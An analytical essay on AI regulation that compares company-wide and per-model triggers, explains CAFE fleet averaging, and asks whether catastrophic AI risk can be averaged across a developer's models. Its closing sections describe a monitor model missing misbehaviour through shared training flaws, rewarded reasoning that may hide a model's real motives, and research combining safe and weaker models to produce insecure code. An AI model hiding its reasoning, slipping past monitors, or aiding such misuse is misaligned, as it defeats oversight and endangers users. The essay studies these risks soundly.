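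Under a similar rule, Larkfield would gain nothing by not looking for dangerous capabilities. The objection is therefore a good argument against using such capabilities as a trigger, but a weak one against requiring every covered developer to test for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that even a trigger might be reasonable for clearly very dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers write it cautiously.

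### The spending trigger and its gaps

Their sample trigger would cover a developer whose research spending reached $1 billion in the previous calendar year or is planned to reach it in the current one. The research must involve training models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of reaching abilities comparable to or better than a typical human's. Lawmakers could change the figure, count only spending on computing, or add a model test. The hybrid, which combines a model trigger with company-wide duties, could set that trigger at a training cost of at least $100 million instead of 10^26 operations.

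Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a technical one, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. Legislators can also follow company budgets more easily than training methods. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups, although other kinds of trigger can do this too. In a June 2025 commentary, the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, as it then stood, applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training runs, which very few start-ups do.

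Spending is also a proxy, and in one way a worse one than compute, because a company can waste a billion dollars. This flaw matters little if the spending trigger only determines who must keep records and answer a regulator's questions. It would matter more if the trigger subjected developers to supervision like that of a nuclear power plant.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting up. If Larkfield spent $1.2 billion a year on research, for example, it could divide itself into two companies that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Corporate law sometimes lets a court disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Bankruptcy courts can treat a group of companies as one, labour law can treat related firms as a single employer, and banking law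 has tests for whether two firms are under common control. They add that a sham division would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

SB 1047 directed courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability, and if the arrangement would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. That clause covers who pays after a violation. A common-control test is better for deciding who must comply, because the regulator need not prove a motive. Under that test, if the same people control both halves of Larkfield, the halves' combined spending is $1.2 billion and the law applies.

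The reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for companies that work together without a common owner. For example, Larkfield could pay an independent laboratory to train its next research model and then license the result. A spending trigger would have to count money that a developer spends through others. This is possible, but it would take more careful drafting than the sample provides.

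Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that a small company might train a dangerous model. If capabilities spread widely enough, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think company-based regulation of the frontier would still be necessary then but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. If only a few smaller firms were involved, a separate company-based regime might work. Otherwise, governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

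Ball's own paper suggests this gap is urgent, because he expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months. At that pace, what costs $1 billion now would cost about $10 million in two years, far below the sample trigger. The estimate is rough, but even a much slower decline would open the gap within a few years.

Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was criticising a model threshold, but his point applies equally to a $1 billion company threshold when a small firm develops the small model. A company threshold helps only when the small model belongs to a large developer, as Larkfield's research model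 does.

Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. Company-wide rules could make that worse by covering Larkfield's email sorter. A sensible law would impose much lighter requirements on the sorter than on the research model, so it would still have to distinguish between models.

### The case for testing each model

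A company manages its security and governance continuously, but it releases a model on a particular day and sometimes cannot undo the release. The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Although Ball favours regulating companies, he notes that people who have a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer often cannot monitor how they use it. In 2025 he judged that the benefits of open-weight models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

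If it does change, good company procedures will not help after thousands of people have downloaded the files. SB 1047 reflected this limit by applying its shutdown duty only to models and copies that the developer still controlled. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the company can correct or withdraw it, so a bad release decision is less final, though the model may still do serious harm in the meantime.

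A named model also gives the regulator something definite to test and refuse. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. Companies follow the testing rules because they need the approval, and the tests give the regulator evidence on which to base a refusal.

The veto can also improve a company's overall conduct. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug companies make more profit from their newest products than from older ones, so even a successful company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator can make approval more likely and faster. Larkfield would be in a similar position if it needed permission for each new flagship. A rule about individual products can therefore achieve some of what people usually expect from company-wide regulation.

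Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring approval at three points: before training, before a developer publishes a model's parameters, and before customers can use the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. Their precedents include the US nuclear regulator, which approves a reactor's construction and operation separately, and the aviation regulator, which approves an aircraft's design before it approves the manufacture of copies. Only approval before training would affect Larkfield's research model, because Larkfield neither publishes the model nor sells access to it.

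Governments have usually regulated after an accident, as when the United States created its aviation regulator following a mid-air collision in 1956. Mark and Scher want controls on AI in place beforehand because, they argue, there may be no recovery from the first disaster with AI that exceeds human intelligence. They think a licensing system would probably survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, partly because the amendment likely does not protect a model's parameters. They see a larger obstacle in timing, since Congress would need to pass a new law and agencies would then write rules more slowly than AI advances.

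Advocates of testing can also argue that company-wide duties may become mere paperwork, since Larkfield could pass its audit with a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing whole companies, but they list this risk among their main worries. They say auditing needs high standards to avoid becoming a "checkbox exercise", and they propose a separate body to oversee the auditors.

The record of drug regulation suggests that the worry is realistic. Regulators often approve a drug on the condition that its manufacturer carries out further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. One likely reason is that the companies already had their approvals, and a duty is easier to neglect when nothing the company wants depends on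 it. The evidence is not conclusive, since companies also fail to report many of the main trials that come before approval.

### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan defend regulating companies by comparing banks with drug manufacturers. American law often regulates the company when its products change quickly, as in banking and insurance, and the product when it changes slowly, as in medicine. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of anything the manufacturer does later. They think AI is more like banking, because a widely used AI service faces new kinds of attack all the time and its safety depends on how the company responds.

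That fairly describes a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but an open-weight model is closer to the pill. After release, the developer's conduct has little effect on the copies other people hold. The comparison therefore supports continuous supervision for hosted models and a check before release for open ones. Real regulators also combine the two approaches. Drug agencies inspect factories and collect reports of side effects, and, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, consumer protection laws regulate particular financial products.

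Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that make drug approval workable. A drug's molecule stays the same, so evidence from thousands of patients all applies to the same product. Regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. They also know which companies are developing drugs and when those companies run trials. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, so it poses little risk.

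Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. It has few leading developers, and their training runs are large enough for computing suppliers to notice. But models keep changing, and a model that fails its tests is still dangerous, because a thief could copy it or the company could use it internally. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell saw the main obstacles to requiring approval as the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They did not think these obstacles ruled out approval permanently. US drug law began in 1906 without giving regulators a veto over most medicines, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell also recognised that AI regulators may not have decades to learn from their mistakes.

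The banking model has problems too. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. AI had no comparable system when they wrote. Close supervision also failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, partly because the stress tests before it had not considered a severe enough fall in house prices. A supervisor who examines the whole company still has to guess what might go wrong, as a model tester does.

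### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, sorts possible triggers into four kinds.

| Threshold | Example for AI | Comparable rule elsewhere | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with 10 or fewer employees need not keep some US workplace injury records | Before training |
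| Cost | Training compute | US clean-air permits for plants that can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit on lead in children's products | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

The report recommends starting from the law's purpose when choosing what triggers its requirements. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups might use company size, one that wants to prevent misuse might use test results, and one that fears widespread disruption might count users. The choice also depends on when the developer can know the figure, how easily it can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. For example, the number of users cannot trigger duties that apply during training,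 because the model attracts users only later. The report also cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that there may be very little visible compliance when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them.

The California Report seems to contradict Ball and Ramakrishnan on company thresholds. It advises against generic thresholds because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did, and because even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by headcount. Such a threshold could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on spending on advanced AI research avoids most of these problems because it ignores headcount and counts only the AI part of a large company's budget. It would still miss a developer that reached the frontier cheaply, so the two sources remain opposed on that point.

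The report also advises against using training compute alone, and suggests it may work best as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. This is close to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on regulation in the United Kingdom, suggests requirements that increase with training compute. The company would have to prevent the theft of its models and give information to regulators, other developers and users, among other obligations. These writers disagree about a good deal, but they all accept that regulators can use a rough measure to identify the right companies if the duties then depend on better information.

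### Where the disagreement remains

The choice of trigger makes little practical difference for now, because almost any sensible trigger would cover most of the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count as building frontier systems. It matters in two situations. A company trigger better covers a large developer's small but dangerous model, while a test of capability or impact better covers a dangerous model from a small firm. A law could apply to any developer that met either test, though the rules would be more complicated.

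The disagreement over duties is more serious. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the requirements should be, so a company-based law could still let a regulator veto individual models. Supporters of approval regulation think a veto is essential. The main argument against a veto is that today's tests may be too weak to justify either refusing or approving a model, in which case it would cause delay without making anyone much safer.

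Better tests would help to settle this, but auditors would still need to examine the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) concludes that audits of models give the most direct insight into dangerous capabilities, while audits of systems and governance give broader and more durable coverage. Brundage and colleagues would use both. They would have auditors periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture, review the company again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

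Larkfield's research model shows why the choice of duties matters more than the trigger. Because the company never releases the model, a regulator would probably learn of it only through a company-wide duty to disclose internal use. Someone would then have to test the model itself to find out how dangerous it was, and the regulator would need the power to stop Larkfield from using it. SB 1047 would have prohibited the internal use of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the research model would have been too small to be covered.

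## How a fleet average works in fuel-economy law

CAFE lets a company offset one product's bad result with another's good one, which no current AI law does. No vehicle passes or fails by itself, so a carmaker can legally sell a pickup that gets only 15 miles per gallon.

### From an oil shock to a legal average

Congress created the programme in December 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) recounts that the aim was to make Americans less dependent on oil from the Middle East. New cars averaged 13.6 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1974. The law aimed to double that to 27.5 mpg by 1985, according to DieselNet's *USA*, a technical summary of American vehicle standards. The country benefited equally whichever cars saved the oil, so Congress had little reason to set a minimum for each car.

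The U.S. Code's *Automobile Fuel Economy* (2011) defines a standard as the lowest average fuel economy that a carmaker's vehicles may have in a model year, which is roughly a year's production. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, must set standards at least 18 months before the model year begins, for no more than five model years at a time, and at the "maximum feasible" level. To decide what is feasible, it weighs the available technology, the economics, other government vehicle standards and the country's need to save energy.

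Passenger cars and light trucks have separate standards, and the one for trucks is less strict. When Parry, Fischer and Harrington wrote *Should Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards Be Tightened?*, the standards were 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 mpg for light trucks. Since model year 2011, the standards have also depended on vehicle size, so two carmakers can have different standards in the same year (NHTSA 2022). Each vehicle now has its own target, but it is used only to calculate the fleet's target.

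Carmakers then test their vehicles on two laboratory driving cycles and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also tests some vehicles in its own laboratory. The EPA calculates an average for each fleet. A carmaker earns credits when a fleet beats its standard and can use credits to cover the gap when a fleet falls short. Until Congress cut the fines to zero in July 2025, it could also pay a fine instead.

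The law blocks some obvious evasions. It treats all cars from companies under common control as one manufacturer's, so a carmaker gains nothing by moving its least efficient models into a subsidiary. The passenger cars that a company builds in the United States must also average at least 27.5 mpg or 92 percent of the projected industry average for passenger cars, whichever is higher. This stops a carmaker from importing efficient small cars to offset inefficient ones built at home. Any single car can still fall below the minimum, because it applies only to the average.

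A company that makes fewer than 10,000 passenger cars a year worldwide can ask NHTSA for a lower standard, which must still be the highest that such a company can feasibly meet.

### The formula

Under the U.S. Code, the EPA calculates a company's CAFE average for passenger cars by first dividing the number of cars of each model by that model's mpg. It adds up the results, then divides the total number of passenger cars the company made by that sum. For equal numbers of 40 mpg and 20 mpg cars, this gives about 26.7 mpg, compared with an ordinary average of 30 mpg. The current federal regulations on eCFR apply the same method to each category of vehicle.

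Fleet average = total vehicles ÷ (vehicles of type A ÷ mpg of A + vehicles of type B ÷ mpg of B + …)

For a carmaker that sells 100,000 cars at 40 mpg and 100,000 at 20 mpg:

200,000 ÷ (100,000 ÷ 40 + 100,000 ÷ 20) = 200,000 ÷ 7,500 = 26.7 mpg

This is a harmonic mean. The fractions represent fuel burned. If every car drives one mile, the economical cars burn 2,500 gallons and the less efficient ones burn 5,000. The fleet therefore travels 200,000 miles on 7,500 gallons, which is 26.7 miles per gallon. An ordinary average of 30 mpg would imply that the fleet burned only 6,667 gallons.

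The difference matters when the carmaker decides what to improve. In the following table, every car drives 10,000 miles a year.

| Fleet of 200,000 cars | Ordinary average | CAFE average | Fuel burned in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 40 mpg, half at 20 mpg | 30 mpg | 26.7 mpg | 75 million gallons |
| The 20 mpg car improves to 25 | 32.5 mpg | 30.8 mpg | 65 million gallons |
| The 40 mpg car improves to 45 | 32.5 mpg | 27.7 mpg | 72.2 million gallons |
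| No car improves, but 150,000 sales are of the 40 mpg car | 35 mpg | 32 mpg | 62.5 million gallons |

An extra 5 mpg saves 10 million gallons on the less efficient car and under 3 million on the more efficient one. With an ordinary average, both improvements would count equally, so the carmaker would choose whichever was cheaper to make. The CAFE average counts each improvement according to the fuel it saves.

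The last row is an example of mix shifting, which means meeting an average by selling more of one product and less of another. The carmaker could do this with discounts and advertising, without redesigning any car. If buyers switch to the more efficient car, the fuel saving is as real as any other. If they buy a less efficient car from a rival instead, the carmaker's average improves but the country may not save any fuel.

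The formula assumes that all vehicles are driven the same distance, so it understates the fuel a fleet burns if its pickups are driven farther than its small cars. The laboratory tests have also become less representative of real driving. DieselNet puts the CAFE figures about 20 to 30 percent above what drivers get on the road. Consumer Reports' *NHTSA Checks the Box on Its Legal Requirement to Set CAFE Standards* equates an official 50.4 mpg with about 38 mpg in real use.

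Alternative fuels complicate the average further. For models that run on alcohol, the regulations divide the measured mpg by 0.15, so a vehicle that gets 15 miles from a gallon of alcohol counts as 100 mpg. The adjusted number no longer measures how much fuel the vehicle burns, though the adjustment may be reasonable if the purpose is to save petroleum. Electric cars also get very high ratings. If the carmaker in the example added 50,000 electric cars rated at 200 mpg, its average would rise from 26.7 to 32.3 mpg, even though its gasoline cars would burn as much as before.

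CAFE also doesn't cap the total fuel that cars burn, so in the terms used for AI developers, it is a portfolio average rather than a portfolio cap. If a carmaker sold twice as many cars in the same proportions, its average would stay at 26.7 mpg, but its customers would burn 150 million gallons a year instead of 75 million. People may also drive more when each mile costs less, which economists call the rebound effect.

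### Why averaging can cost less

Economists like averaging because it lets a company make the cheapest improvements first. Suppose a carmaker sells equal numbers of a hatchback and a van, and both burn 5 gallons per 100 miles, which is 20 mpg. The government wants to bring this down to 4 gallons, or 25 mpg. The hatchback has an old engine that is easy to replace, while the van's is already good. The invented costs per vehicle are:

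| Improvement | Hatchback | Van |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the first gallon per 100 miles | $400 | $1,500 |
| Saving the second gallon per 100 miles | $700 | $2,500 |

If every vehicle has to reach 25 mpg, the carmaker must save one gallon on each. This costs $400 for the hatchback and $1,500 for the van, a total of $1,900. If only the average has to reach 25 mpg, the carmaker can save both gallons on the hatchback for $1,100 and leave the van unchanged. The hatchback then gets 33.3 mpg, the van still gets 20, and the CAFE average is 25. The two vehicles together burn the same amount of fuel under either rule, but the carmaker spends $800 less under the average.

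The government could in principle get the same result by setting limits of 33.3 mpg for hatchbacks and 20 mpg for vans. But it would need to know what each improvement costs, and the company with those figures would have a reason to exaggerate them. An average lets the company choose which vehicles to improve. It also avoids a problem with a uniform minimum, which has to be low enough for vans and pickups to meet and so may require no improvement in small cars.

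How much averaging saves depends on how much the vehicles' costs differ. If both vehicles had the hatchback's costs, the carmaker would spend $800 in total to save one gallon on each, and averaging would not lower that total. Averaging also affects customers unequally, since van buyers in the example keep paying the same fuel bills.

The argument can extend to separate companies. According to NHTSA (2025), the original reason for letting carmakers sell each other credits was that a company that could improve cheaply would exceed the standard and sell its surplus to one with higher costs.

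However, a carmaker looks for the cheapest way to raise its official average, which may not be the cheapest way to save fuel. The EPA began giving carmakers extra allowances for certain air-conditioning systems and for devices whose benefits the laboratory tests could not detect, such as systems that switch off the engine when the vehicle stops. According to NHTSA, carmakers adopted these devices widely although their benefits on the road were uncertain. NHTSA was arguing for a much looser programme when it wrote this, so it had reason to emphasise the failures. But the incentive is real and would exist under any rule that depended on a score.

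### What the programme achieved

DieselNet reports that new cars averaged 27.0 mpg by 1985, half a mile per gallon short of the goal. Their fuel use had fallen over the first decade from about 7.4 gallons per 100 miles to 3.7. The target for cars then stayed at around 27.5 mpg until 2010, after which Congress and successive administrations changed it often.

| Law or rule | Level it aimed for or projected | Model year |
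|---|---|---|
| 1975 law | 27.5 mpg, passenger cars only | 1985 |
| 2007 law | At least 35 mpg, cars and light trucks | 2020 |
| 2010 rule | 34.1 mpg | 2016 |
| 2012 rule | 48.7 to 49.7 mpg | 2025 |
| 2020 rule | 40.4 mpg | 2026 |
| 2022 rule | About 49 mpg | 2026 |
| 2024 rule | 50.4 mpg | 2031 |
| 2026 rule | 34.9 mpg | 2031 |

The later increases look larger in miles per gallon than in fuel saved. Going from 27.5 to 35 mpg saves about 0.8 gallons per 100 miles, compared with the 3.7 gallons that carmakers saved between 1974 and 1985. Most of the easy savings came early, when the typical new car used a lot of fuel.

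It is harder to tell how much of this the standards caused. Fuel was expensive in the 1970s and early 1980s, which gave drivers a reason to want economical cars, and carmakers might have built many of them without any law. NHTSA credits the programme with the improvements Congress wanted, but also blames it for making early cars smaller and more dangerous in a crash, and for encouraging companies to replace station wagons with vehicles that counted as light trucks.

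Two facts suggest that the standards caused much of the improvement in fuel economy. Carmakers came very close to the legal target in 1985, which would be unlikely if they had been responding only to fuel prices. And when oil prices collapsed in 1986, the fuel economy of new cars did not fall back to its early-1970s level. Neither fact is conclusive, because Congress may have chosen a target that it expected carmakers to reach anyway, and a company that has paid to develop a more efficient engine will probably keep using it after fuel becomes cheap.

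The years after 1985 don't settle the question, because the target for cars didn't change for much of the time that fuel was cheap, and both explanations predict little progress under those conditions. A Consumer Reports analysis cited by NPR found that vehicles became about 30 percent more efficient between model years 2003 and 2021. But fuel prices rose early in that period, the standards began to tighten in model year 2011, and the EPA added separate limits on greenhouse gases a year later. Those limits were harder to avoid because, according to DieselNet, a carmaker could pay a fine instead of meeting CAFE but not instead of meeting the EPA's rules.

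Comparing carmakers shows a standard's effect better than comparing years, because carmakers all face the same fuel prices but the standard constrains only those whose fleets would otherwise fall below it. If those companies improve faster than small-car makers that already comply, the standard probably caused the difference. The test is imperfect because companies that start with less efficient vehicles also have more easy improvements left.

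CAFE probably made American cars substantially more fuel-efficient, especially in its first decade, but the fleet averages alone don't show how much of the gain it caused. Progress was also not continuous, because the target for cars barely moved for about 25 years. Andy Su, an attorney at the Environmental Defense Fund, leaves out that period when he says in Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) that the standards have "steadily" improved vehicles for decades.

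### The 2026 reset

NHTSA's administrator signed the agency's latest rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on 25 September 2026. It rewrites the standards for model years 2022 to 2031 and changes how the programme classifies vehicles. The agency projects an industry average of roughly 34.9 mpg in model year 2031, compared with 50.4 under the 2024 rule (St. John, *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules*, 2026). On those figures, the average new vehicle would burn about 44 percent more fuel per mile than under the old standards.

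This drop comes almost entirely from a lower starting point rather than slower annual increases. The 2024 rule started from the roughly 49 mpg that carmakers already had to reach by 2026, while the new one starts from a much lower standard for 2022. The annual increases are similar. The 2024 rule raised the standards by only 0 to 2 percent a year, according to Columbia Law School's *NHTSA Finalizes CAFE Standards for Passenger Cars and Light Trucks*, and the new rule raises them by up to 1 percent, NPR reports. Roll Call reports that carmakers have already sold or begun building most of the vehicles up to model year 2027, so the practical effect begins with 2028. Lowering the standards for past years still helps to justify the low standards for later ones.

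The statute makes it easier to loosen a standard than to tighten one. NHTSA must give 18 months' notice before tightening a standard, so its 2022 rule could not change standards for model years before 2024. It can loosen a standard without that notice.

NHTSA defends the lower numbers partly by citing the statute, which forbids it to consider the fuel economy of cars that run only on alternative fuels, including electricity, when it decides what level is feasible. In its 2025 proposal, the agency argued that earlier rules had broken this restriction by including electric cars, with their very high ratings, in the fleet used to calculate future increases. The new standards reflect what gasoline and diesel vehicles can achieve, including hybrids that don't plug in. The restriction gives NHTSA a serious legal argument, but it does not show that 34.9 mpg is the most carmakers can feasibly achieve.

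Supporters and opponents also disagree about the cost to drivers. The Transportation Department estimates that the rule will take $1,300 off the average price of a new vehicle. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, NHTSA's own analysis shows drivers spending about $1,600 more on fuel. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a buyer saves on the price at once and pays for the fuel over many years, but they suggest that the rule doesn't save the average driver much. Economist Sue Helper told NPR she doubts that fuel-economy standards explain most of the rise in car prices, and pointed to larger vehicles, tariffs, supply problems and expensive extras.

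Sources disagree about whether 34.9 mpg would be an improvement. Roll Call describes it as a modest increase on a 2024 average of about 30.1 mpg. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) says the rule would allow the 2031 fleet to be less efficient than the 2024 one. The two may be using different measures. Official test results are 20 to 30 percent higher than what drivers get, so if the 30.1 figure describes real driving, the comparable figure for 2031 would be about 27 to 29 mpg.

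The center was one of five groups that challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 2 October. *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, announced another lawsuit the same day by a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities. The center cites an NHTSA estimate that the rule will increase fuel use by more than 121 billion gallons through 2050. Even if the courts restore the old standards, a carmaker that misses them will pay no fine unless Congress brings the fines back.

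Every rule since 1975, including the latest, has kept the fleet average, so using an average has not stopped governments from setting very different levels of strictness. The latest rule may also help separate the effect of standards from that of fuel prices. In the 1970s, both pushed carmakers in the same direction. Now the government has relaxed the standards while gasoline costs close to $4.50 a gallon, according to a September NPR report. If gasoline stays expensive and new cars become more fuel-efficient anyway, it will be hard to credit CAFE.

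## Whether risk can be averaged or added across models

Under the US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, a carmaker's efficient hybrids can offset its less efficient pickups. This kind of offsetting is harmless under three conditions. The total harm has to be the sum of what each product contributes. A unit of harm has to matter equally wherever it arises. And regulators have to be able to measure the harm, or they can't tell whether the gain in one product is as large as the loss in another.

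Fuel roughly meets these conditions. Gallons add up across cars, and because Congress wanted to save oil, it didn't matter which cars saved it. The official mileage figures are flawed, but a laboratory can at least measure how much fuel a car burns in a test.

Congress could use an average because it was regulating fuel use, but cars also cause harms that don't meet the conditions for averaging. A heavy pickup endangers the people it might hit, and they are no safer if the same company sells a small car in another state. Soot does more damage in a crowded city than in a desert.

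Some harms from AI add up across models, as fuel use adds up across cars. If Larkfield's small model wrongly deletes 1,000 emails a day and its flagship wrongly deletes 500, customers lose 1,500 emails a day, and a fix that saves 200 of them helps customers about as much in either model. But the state laws on frontier models mainly address catastrophes. These are rare events, and the probability of a rare event behaves differently from a quantity that accumulates every day.

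### Averages and totals in a worked example

Suppose a developer has ten models. Nine each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and the tenth has a 1 percent chance. Assume also that the risks are independent, so a catastrophe from one model doesn't change the chance of one from another.

The average risk is easy to work out:

(9 × 0.1% + 1%) ÷ 10 = 0.19%

To find the chance of at least one catastrophe, start with the chance that there are none. Each of the nine safer models has a 0.999 chance of getting through the year, and the tenth has a 0.99 chance. Multiplying all ten figures gives the chance that every model gets through, and subtracting the result from one gives the chance that at least one doesn't. In general, the answer is one minus the product of (1 − p) over all models, where p is each model's chance of causing a catastrophe:

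Chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.99 = 1.89%

Now the developer adds ten trivial models, each with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk per model falls by almost half, but the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe goes up.

| Portfolio | Average risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
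| Nine models at 0.1%, one at 1% | 0.19% | 1.89% |
| The same ten, plus ten at 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.99% |
| Twenty models at 0.1% | 0.10% | 1.98% |
| Ten models at 0.1% | 0.10% | 1.00% |

A law that limited the average to 0.15 percent would prohibit the first portfolio and allow the second, although the second is slightly more dangerous. If the developer improves its riskiest model instead (last row), the average is again 0.10 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe is about half as large.

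A per-model rule fails in the opposite way. A limit of 0.1 percent per model would rule out the model at 1 percent but allow the twenty models in the third row, which each just meet the limit and together have a 1.98 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developer kept that portfolio unchanged for ten years, the chance would reach about 18 percent. A law could limit both each model's risk and the total, though limiting the total raises other problems.

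A defender of offsetting could point out that the overall chance of a catastrophe is almost the sum of the models' individual risks. The ten risks in the first row sum to 1.9 percent, and the exact overall chance is 1.89 percent. So if the developer let one model's risk rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent and cut the riskiest model's from 1 to 0.9 percent, the overall chance would hardly change. This holds when the risks are small and independent, so catastrophic risk can come closer to meeting the first condition than one might expect.

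The problem in the table comes from dividing by the number of models. CAFE also divides by the number of vehicles, but a carmaker can't easily add 100,000 economical cars to improve its average, because each one costs thousands of dollars to build and needs a buyer, who might otherwise have bought a different car. A developer can release another small model cheaply, without replacing a dangerous one. For AI, total risk is therefore a better guide than average risk.

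Even the total counts all catastrophes equally, although one of the ten models might be capable of causing a billion dollars of damage and another of killing a million people. A regulator could weight each probability by the size of the harm, but then a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people would count the same as a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million, since both come to one expected death. Many people would consider the second risk worse, because a country recovers from an accident that kills 100 people and might not recover from one that kills a million. If they are right, the second condition fails, and a developer should not be able to trade one risk for the other at that rate.

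### Failures with a shared cause

Models from one developer are unlikely to fail independently. They may learn from the same data, go through the same safety training and run on the same computers, and the same people may decide whether they are ready. Reactors at one nuclear plant can also share a cause of failure. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down within days. A risk estimate that treated the reactors as independent would have put the chance of three meltdowns in that time at practically zero.

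AI developers have already made mistakes that affected more than one model. According to a report on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally let the models' written reasoning influence their rewards in about 2.7 percent of training episodes for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the figure a lower bound. Developers read this reasoning to understand why a model acts as it does, and rewarding it may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but hides the real explanation. The disclosure doesn't show that either model became dangerous, but anyone who relied on the reasoning to judge both models could have misjudged them for the same reason.

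A shared cause can greatly change the total risk. In the portfolio of twenty models, each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they all share a possible flaw that would lead either to catastrophes from all of them or to none, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 0.1 percent. If no two models could cause catastrophes in the same year, the chance is 2 percent. The total can fall anywhere in between, depending on how much the causes overlap, so a regulator who knew every model's risk exactly could still be wrong about the total by a factor of twenty. For the portfolio with one model at 1 percent, the range is only 1 to 1.9 percent, because that model accounts for most of the risk.

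Shared flaws don't reduce the expected number of catastrophes, which is 0.02 a year in every case. With a fully shared flaw, all twenty catastrophes happen together, one year in a thousand. That could be much worse than twenty separate accidents, because hospitals and banks that depended on one of the models couldn't switch to another. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, whose experiments are discussed below, cite 2022 research by Bommasani and others suggesting that models' failures are correlated and that using models together makes the problem worse.

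Shared flaws can also defeat a developer's safety checks. Larkfield's research model might try something dangerous in 1 percent of its projects, while a second model that monitors it misses 1 percent of dangerous attempts. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous attempt gets through in one project in 10,000. But if Larkfield trained both models in the same way, the flaw that makes the first misbehave might also make the second miss the misbehavior. In the worst case, the monitor would miss every attempt, and one would get through in every 100 projects.

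Tests of each model can easily miss such a flaw, particularly if the developer uses the same faulty test on all of them. Larkfield would have a better chance of finding the flaw by examining its general methods for training and testing models, and a single fix might then make all its models safer. This is a good reason for developer-wide duties on training and testing.

### Models that change each other's risk

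A model's risk can depend on which other models are available, but the formula treats it as a fixed number. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether people could misuse models in combination even when each seemed safe by itself. They paired frontier models, which are capable but refuse harmful requests, with weaker models that refuse less often but usually lack the skill to do much harm.

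The combinations were often far more successful than either model alone. On a test of writing code with a deliberate security flaw, the pair with the largest gain succeeded 43 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent or less for each model alone. The frontier model did nothing its developer would have considered harmful, and nobody had to bypass its safeguards. Jones and colleagues also found that success tended to increase when either the strong or the weak model improved.

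Another AI model judged the experiment's results, and AI also wrote the test questions, so the exact percentages might not hold elsewhere. The models are also old, and a few pairs gained little or nothing from being combined. But the jump from 3 to 43 percent is too large to be explained by slightly lenient grading, and the reason for it doesn't depend on those particular models.

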